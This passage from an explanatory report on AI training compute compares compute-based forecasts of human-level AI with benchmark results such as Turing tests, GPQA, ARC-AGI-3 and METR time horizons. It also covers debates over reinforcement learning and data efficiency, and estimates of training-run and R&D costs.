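| Benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard, 90% chance | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 10 days |
| Benchmarks | Near-perfect on GPT-3's tests, earliest | 3 × 10²⁶ | 87 days | 6 days |
| Benchmarks | Near-perfect on GPT-3's tests, more likely | 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 24 to 240 years | 19 months to 16 years |
| Benchmarks | Crowd workers' error rate on the easiest tests to extrapolate | 10²⁷ | 9.5 months | 19 days |
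| Benchmarks | Human score on LAMBADA, slower trend | 10³⁰ | 790 years | 53 years |
| Direct Approach | Passing over an average scientific paper | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 130 years | 9 years |
| Direct Approach | Barnett's central range | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ | 790 to 79 million years | 53 to 5 million years |
| Brain | One lifetime | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| Brain | One lifetime, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 9.5 months | 19 days |
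| Brain | Brain-sized network, quickest feedback | 10³⁰ | 790 years | 53 years |

A real run would not achieve the times under a day, because a run that small could not use so many chips efficiently. In four weeks, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1.5 million can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The larger cluster could complete the training estimated by the lifetime anchor within weeks, with or without Cotra's factor, and the same is true for several of the benchmark estimates. The training estimated by the Direct Approach would take far longer.

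Most of these estimates assume the algorithms available when they were made, and better algorithms would shorten the runs. If the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight months since early 2023, Barnett's lower figure of 10³⁰ FLOP would now be about 2 × 10²⁸, which would take fourteen months on 1.5 million chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that some of that saving may appear only when developers move to larger runs, but going from today's runs to 10²⁸ FLOP would be such a move.

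### How the predictions have fared

Developers have since trained models at several of these levels. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates roughly 10,000-fold growth since 2020, which puts the largest undisclosed runs well above 10²⁶.

The lifetime anchor without Cotra's factor has failed as a prediction about language models. Llama 3.1 used 38 times the central estimate and could not do everything an adult can. Alexander had written that if human-level AI took only 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI should have stumbled on it while working towards GPT-4, but GPT-4 used about 20 times that much without reaching human level. Cotra's low weight on the anchor looks right for the methods developers actually used. These results don't rule out Byrnes's version, but only because it concerns an algorithm nobody has found yet. The estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP is harder to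 judge, since the largest undisclosed runs may only now be reaching it.

Gwern's forecast for next-word prediction failed in the other direction, since models had already passed people when it appeared.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores has given the best predictions. GPT-4's scores matched a trend that Finnveden had drawn mainly from models trained with less than a fiftieth of its computation. Leading systems have since passed 90 per cent on undergraduate examinations, helped by post-training and extra computation during use. Finnveden's warning also held up, at least until late 2025, when most experts still thought no system could carry out a project of several days alone.

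The Direct Approach is nearly impossible to refute by waiting, because its upper bound of 10³⁵ FLOP would still be correct if human-level systems arrived at 10²⁷, and no developer will reach 10³⁵ in the foreseeable future. Its prediction that a judge needs about 490 tokens to recognise GPT-3's text is at least consistent with the trouble people had in recognising the model's news articles, although those readers were not the trained experts the method assumes. Today's chatbots are poor test cases because post-training gives them a distinctive style, which can make their text easier to recognise even as they become more capable. To avoid this problem, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would read text from a person or a base model one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure which it was. Comparing their stopping points with an ideal judge's would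 measure the slowdown factor, and could narrow the estimate by several orders of magnitude without training a larger model.

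## What systems trained this way can do, and whether text is enough

### Passing as a person

The Turing test resembles the reading experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed, except that the judge can ask questions. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised versions with separate groups of participants. Each judge talked to both partners at once for five minutes. Judges who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. The judges chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, not significantly different from chance.

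The Llama result is the most relevant to the question because Meta has published how it trained the model. By this standard, about eleven weeks of pre-training on part of the web, with some post-training, were enough.

But the standard has little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o as a baseline, and judges took it for the person 21 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements into questions, scored 23 per cent. GPT-4o has far more knowledge to draw on than ELIZA but did no better, so success in this test probably depends a great deal on conversational style.

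Five minutes is also a short time. Someone who types 40 words a minute without stopping produces 200 words in that time, or about 270 tokens. The Direct Approach estimates that a human judge needs about 490 tokens to recognise even GPT-3's text, though a judge who can ask questions should need fewer. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's own instructions more strictly, and only one participant mistook the model for the person. They conclude that it is premature to claim a model has passed. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the stricter rules may not be the only reason for the different result.

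A later experiment in Finland favours the models again. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, a language its researchers expected a model to imitate less well. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be about two-thirds.

### Expert exams

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is harder than the undergraduate examinations on which leading systems score over 90 per cent, and has a better human baseline. Experts in the relevant subject got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even with half an hour per question and access to the web, and GPT-4 got 39 per cent. In 2024 OpenAI tested people with doctorates on a more selective subset. They scored about 70 per cent, and its o1 model scored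 about 78. Google reported 91.9 per cent on the same subset for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Models can beat specialists on exam questions in the specialists' own subjects. Some of this advantage may come from having seen the questions during training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the software company Cursor's programming model, notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular coding test after finding that leading models could write out the official solutions from memory.

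Exam scores also don't show how often a model answers wrongly when it should not answer at all. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers and is scored from −100 to +100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the best score as 54.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Memory of the web helps much less with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play. For each level, it took the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes everyone who failed, so the baseline is a higher standard than the average person's performance. Each game had human testers who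 solved it, but no typical player solved them all.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose abruptly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7 in the spring. In September, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and compresses long histories to fit in the model's input. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when set to use no extra reasoning, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

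OpenAI had already argued for the second kind of test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes what the same two features did for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted general settings that every customer can use but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparisons between models still need a single harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that same harness.

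The adapter is arguably the fairer test for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their earlier moves, and the reasons for them, without having to write anything down. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Newer models still score very differently in the two harnesses, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for the technology site Paktechstan. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 with the Standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

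### Long software tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures performance by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time the task takes a person. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives models the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The model may finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

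METR's horizon estimates rise from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The trend depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year.

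METR's tasks have since become too easy. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so the model fails too few of them for METR to find the length at which its success rate falls to half.

The horizon is much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, models that act by themselves through software tools, completed tasks from the company's own researchers. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at around three hours or less, under a fifth of METR's 16 hours.

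The two measurements used different tasks and probably different models, but the size of the gap is plausible. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, whereas research at a company depends on other people's code, plans and unwritten habits. The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models.

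Another reason for the gap, according to Cursor, is that the public tests it examined seldom require a model to work out what a vague request means. In those tests, median descriptions ran from 1,185 to 3,055 characters and the solutions changed 7 to 10 lines of code. In Cursor's own collection of real programming requests, the median description had only 390 characters, but the solution changed 181 lines.

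### Whole occupations

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The OpenAI test closest to that definition is GDPval, published in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks such as legal briefs and engineering plans, along with their own finished work. Other professionals compared that work with a model's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that they rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In December, it reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 71 per cent on the same measure.

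This is good evidence about single assignments, but a job involves more than completing assignments. The GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and the necessary files, while an employee has to find out what needs doing, ask the right people and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. Nobody has published a test in which models and a matched group of people both do whole jobs for months.

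The newest results have not closed the gap either. EconoTimes (2026), reporting on GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up, but this does not show how either model compares with a professional. General rankings such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index do not show this either. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

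Reliability is a particular obstacle to doing whole jobs. OpenAI reports that, on a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in every one of five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, that would mean it answered about 91 per cent correctly on a single attempt. Judgement is another obstacle. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what the user wanted. His evidence is users' reports, which are less systematic than a test but cover something most tests leave out.

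### What pre-training contributes

All the systems in these comparisons had post-training, so their results can't be credited to the weeks of pre-training alone. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions shows how much each stage adds, which varies by task.

Early post-training added almost nothing to exam scores, because the base model already had the knowledge. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exam questions, and the version trained on human feedback averaged 74.0. But post-training made answers much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

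Results in mathematics are different. In January 2025 DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to further train the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which it had pre-trained in 54 days. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt in a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training, in which a predictor is trained on a very large body of data. As evidence, he published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. The loss fell by about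 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the four years before.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from the figures that pre-training is still improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, looks at the earlier, flatter part of the curve. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while the loss hardly moved, so he infers that most of those gains probably came from post-training.

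The two readings are compatible because they concern different years. The second is weaker than it seems, because a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability, as in Gwern's example of pronouns. Both readings are based on one company's code, and a model can get better at predicting code without getting better at much else.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the reward is usually 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise (*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each question, and the software compares each solution's reward with the group's average.

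Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The model tends to repeat whatever steps led to right answers, such as checking its work, so nobody has to show it how to reason.

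If all eight solutions are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that can learn only from its own successes seems unable to learn anything it couldn't already do at least occasionally. This has led to a dispute over whether the method creates abilities or only draws out those the base model already has.

Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

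1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 2 per cent, the base model usually fails on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises p to 60 per cent, the model seems to have gained an ability, but the base model could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models this way in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning often raised success on the first attempt, but didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. The range can narrow because the trained model concentrates on a few approaches and stops using unusual ones. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later work that also found that training activated existing abilities more than it added new knowledge.

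These comparisons are weakened by the fact that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the competition DeepSeek used for its test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Part of the base models' apparent ability may therefore be luck, at least on problems with short answers.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do, and that the model then combines these steps into solutions the base model could not produce. For example, if a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each right 60 per cent of the time, it completes all 30 about once in 4.5 million attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in five. The base model can solve the problem, but too rarely for a success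 to appear in any practical number of attempts.

Cursor's results also favour this side. Its programming model improved during reinforcement learning both on average and in the best of several attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the best-of-several result should have stayed nearly flat. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover only programming. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that the standard method is limited but argues that ordering the tasks can overcome this, because it gives the model some successes to learn from.

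Reinforcement learning can in principle create new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from only the rules and games against itself. For language models, current evidence suggests that the base model strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve but does not set an absolute limit. In another experiment, Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Better pre-training and more reinforcement learning therefore seem to add to each other, and a developer who stops at the base model gives up much of what its training text could have provided.

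### Whether text leaves out too much

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, argues that no amount of text can be enough. In 2024 he compared a language model's training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. He estimated that the largest models are trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, about one-fiftieth as much. He also argues that language describes only a small part of what people know about the physical world, and that a system needs this knowledge to plan and to predict the results of its actions.

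LeCun's comparison of quantities is weaker now than when he made it. By his count, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are about a fifteenth of the child's total, and the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens equal it.

The choice of unit matters even more. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before. Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours come to only 1.7 billion tokens, far less than GPT-3's training text. LeCun's figure for a second of sight is more than 100,000 times as large as theirs, and nobody knows which is the better measure for learning. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn to reason, although touch and hearing provide some of the same information.

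LeCun's second point, about what text leaves out, is stronger, and experiments with robots partly support it. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across the ten tasks. All nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse, but it repeatedly failed to grasp things. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed only five dishes.

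Some of this failure may come from the software between the model and the robot. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five out of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. That doesn't explain the failure with the laundry, but it shows that a poor score can reflect a model's tools as well as its knowledge.

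Many developers also train on images and video. According to the corrected version of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, ten years of online video come to about 4,000 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the web. LeCun's argument therefore counts against training on text alone, but "the whole internet" can also include images and video. He also thinks that predicting every detail of a video is the wrong way to learn from it, and proposes predicting a more abstract description instead. If he is right, adding video to the same kind of model will help less than the token count suggests.

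### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, objects to learning by imitation. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, but an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He takes intelligence to mean achieving goals in the world, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as such a goal. An animal sees the results of its actions and corrects itself, but a language model in ordinary use gets no such correction, so it cannot find out when it is wrong.

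Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of larger language models often cite it, but Sutton thinks these models partly rely on human knowledge too, because they depend on what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

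Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks answers part of this objection. It gives the model a goal and rewards correct answers, regardless of who might have given them. But this feedback exists only where software can check the result, such as by running a program's tests, and developers usually stop this training before releasing the model. ARC-AGI-3 provides a second answer. Astra explored unknown games, formed rules about them and corrected its plans without any change to its parameters, though actions in these games have far simpler consequences than in real life. Sutton could accept both results and still say that the model stops learning when it matters most.

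Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects more from language models than Sutton does but sees a related gap. In another 2025 interview with Patel, he put human-level agents about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. A new employee who hears on Monday how a company does something still knows it on Friday, but a model's parameters do not change between conversations, so it can use only information from its training data or current input.

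The usual remedy is to save notes and put them back into the input. Cursor trains its model to summarise its own work when the input gets too long, and rewards the summaries that lead to success. Such memory can help a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model gained 37 points from a better way of keeping its earlier reasoning. But those games are short, while notes from a year of work would be too long to reread, and some skills are hard to write down. Developers can train the model again on new material, but that is a slow and expensive way to teach it one company's procedures.

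### A child's hundred million words

DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 25 trillion words of text. According to Oh and Linzen, a child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, which is 250,000 times fewer. This gap suggests that people learn language much more efficiently than models do, and that today's training methods lack an important part of how people learn it.

One reply is that children do not start from nothing, because evolution has already trained the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Karpathy argues something similar when he calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", a crude way to reach a useful starting point. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, so the genome can't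 hold anything like a trained network. It could encode a better learning method, but that would support the original point, since developers would still have to find one.

A trained model can also learn far more efficiently than it did during training. GPT-3 could already pick up a simple task from a few examples in its input. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline to work out and win games that were new to it, though some of this may be familiarity with the format, since developers can practise on the public games.

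This kind of puzzle-solving does not always require training on the internet, either. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The previous year's competition winner had scored 24.03 per cent. The 76-million-parameter model can only solve this kind of puzzle, and it is smaller than the smallest model in Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 series.

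Data efficiency matters little in chemistry, law and common programming languages, because people have written down thousands of examples of almost everything in those fields. A company that already has 30 trillion tokens gains nothing by training on only 100 million words. Efficiency matters more for a company's internal procedures, a new line of research or a two-year project, which leave few public records but which an employee learns from a few months of practice. Published tests also provide the least evidence in these areas about how models compare with people.

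## What a run costs and what the weeks leave out

A four-week run on the largest known data centre would use about a billion H100-hours, which would cost about $2 billion at a typical rental price of $2 an hour. The 34-day run over 400 trillion tokens on 100,000 chips would cost about $160 million. Both figures are based on renting the chips and exclude the cost of everything the company does before the final run.

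### Renting and owning

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a run, which Li used for GPT-3, is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. That price covers the chip, the server, electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit, so the estimate is an upper bound for a company with its own chips (Epoch AI, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, 2023).

A company that owns its chips still has them after the run, so it pays only for electricity and for the value the chips lose in the meantime. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculate the lost value as:

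depreciation = value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the value per chip includes its share of the servers and network. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the equipment loses value. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve. At that rate, equipment worth $50,000 is worth about $36,000 a year later.

Epoch AI used both methods for Grok 4, which xAI, now SpaceXAI, released in July 2025. It estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost:

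246 million × $2 = $492 million

Epoch AI's $490 million total for owned chips consists of electricity and depreciation. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average power is below the maximum. The result is about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, or some 310 million kilowatt-hours in total. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, the electricity costs $40 million. The other $450 million is depreciation. It equals $1.83 per chip-hour, which by Cottier and colleagues' formula corresponds to about $50,000 of equipment per chip.

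Both totals start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement supports only the price per hour. Epoch AI inferred the number of hours largely from xAI's public statements, which it calls vague. It also estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to run at 56 per cent of their 16-bit peak, a higher rate than in any of the runs whose length is known. At 40 per cent, the run would have taken more chip-hours and cost about $690 million. Training partly with 8-bit numbers could explain the higher rate.

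### Why published figures disagree

Cost estimates for the same model can differ several times over because they cover different expenses. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues give $40 million for depreciation and electricity in the final run, $90 million for hardware over the whole development, and $800 million to buy the chips. The $800 million matters to a company that has no chips yet, and the $40 million to one that will use its chips again.

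The estimated cost also depends on the method. For models released up to 2023, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on depreciation and electricity. Depreciation in turn depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. Epoch AI's 2023 report assumed that developers replace their chips after two years, which makes depreciation 55 per cent higher than in the formula above. Google's chips are harder to price because Google rents them out but does not sell them. For one generation, Cottier and colleagues used a value between $2,200, the estimated manufacturing cost of a chip, and $12,100, the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

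Even the hourly rental price is uncertain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the same model took 2.5 million hours and cost $2.9 million, or $1.16 an hour. DeepSeek also notes that its total excludes earlier research and experiments, but people often quote the number without saying so.

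Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists chip-hours that other developers have disclosed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

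| Model | Year | Final training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | Epoch AI, by both methods |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $390 million | Middle of Epoch AI's ranges |
| Hailuo 02 | 2025 | $18 million ($5–51 million) | Denain and Wu |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | about $12 million | 6 million H200-hours at $2 |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 2025 | about $4.2 million | 2.1 million H100-hours at $2 |
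| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | $2.75 million | Its developers, at $2 an hour |
| Magic's larger model | 2026 | about $4 million | Magic |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | €0.5 million | Its developers, at €2 an hour |

The leading closed models of 2026 are missing because their developers do not publish chip-hours, and Epoch AI's list of training costs ends with Grok 4. Past trends allow a rough estimate of their cost. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI now gives 3.5-fold, which is close to the rate implied by its figures for annual growth in computation (fivefold) and in chips' performance per dollar (1.49-fold). Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the estimated cost grew about threefold a year. If costs have kept growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, the most expensive run of November 2026 cost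 between $1.6 billion and $2.6 billion.

Such projections have failed before. In January 2023, Epoch AI extended the trend for large models and projected that a training run would cost $80 million at the start of 2030, with an upper limit of $700 million. Grok 4 cost six times the $80 million projection more than four years before that date. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's.

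### Computation outside the final run

OpenAI's research spending did not fall even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of this pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the 2024 total. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes GLM-5.

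To get these shares, Epoch AI divided the estimated cost of each company's final runs by its total spending on computation for research and development. The two Chinese companies reported their totals when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI's $5 billion is based on press reports of documents it had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had spent only $1 billion on research in 2024, the share would be 12 per cent.

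For most of the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated chip-hours from the computation and multiplied them by a rental price. They ran 50,000 simulations, varying pre-training utilisation from 15 to 35 per cent and the price from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for training months before a release, they matched each year's spending to models released in a period shifted one quarter later. They estimated that final runs cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

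MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Excluding them lowers it to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research on them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. All three shares would be higher if measured in FLOP rather than dollars, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

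Based mainly on projects from 2020 to 2022, Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. OpenAI's 2024 spending was ten times the cost of its final runs. Part of the gap exists because a company's yearly budget also pays for research on later models.

The figures for Olmo 3 avoid that problem because they cover one family of models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison (2026) reports that experiments, failed runs and other development took 82.2 per cent of the computation, or 4.6 times as much as the final runs. Morrison compares this with about 50 per cent in an earlier paper, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). But that paper put the impact of development at about 50 per cent of the impact of training, which is about a third of the total. Development's share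 has therefore grown more than Morrison's comparison suggests.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the 82.2 per cent. The published runs for Olmo 3's two sizes add up to about 1.7 million chip-hours. At the power Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, those runs would use 2.2 gigawatt-hours. That is 18 per cent of the 12.3 gigawatt-hours Morrison reports for the whole project, which leaves about 82 per cent for the rest of the project. By the same conversion, the whole project took about 9.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $19 million, seven times the published $2.75 million.

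Many individual experiments are small. The Olmo team chose its training text partly by comparing models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. One such run takes about 400 H100-hours and costs about $800. Models that small often do no better than chance on hard tests, so the team measured how well the models predicted the correct answers rather than how often they answered correctly.

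Large experiments account for most of the cost. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined every training run for Moshi, a speech model developed in Paris, and found that 13 per cent of the runs used nearly 90 per cent of the computation. Failed runs were ten times as common as ablations, which change one part of a system to see what it contributes, but each failed run used less computation.

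The length of the final run also leaves out the work of preparing the text. The Olmo 3 team gathered and cleaned 9 trillion tokens for pre-training, then made a mix of about 6 trillion from them. It built new software to remove duplicates on that scale and used a model to convert scientific PDFs into plain text. Companies that make synthetic data also need chips to generate it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will come to use 20 per cent of its computation for synthetic data and 35 per cent for experiments.

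Staff pay is another large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and that electricity made up only 2 to 6 per cent.

### Post-training and its waiting time

Developers have disclosed very different amounts of post-training:

| Model | Stage | Chip-hours | Share of all training | Days |
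|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | Not disclosed |
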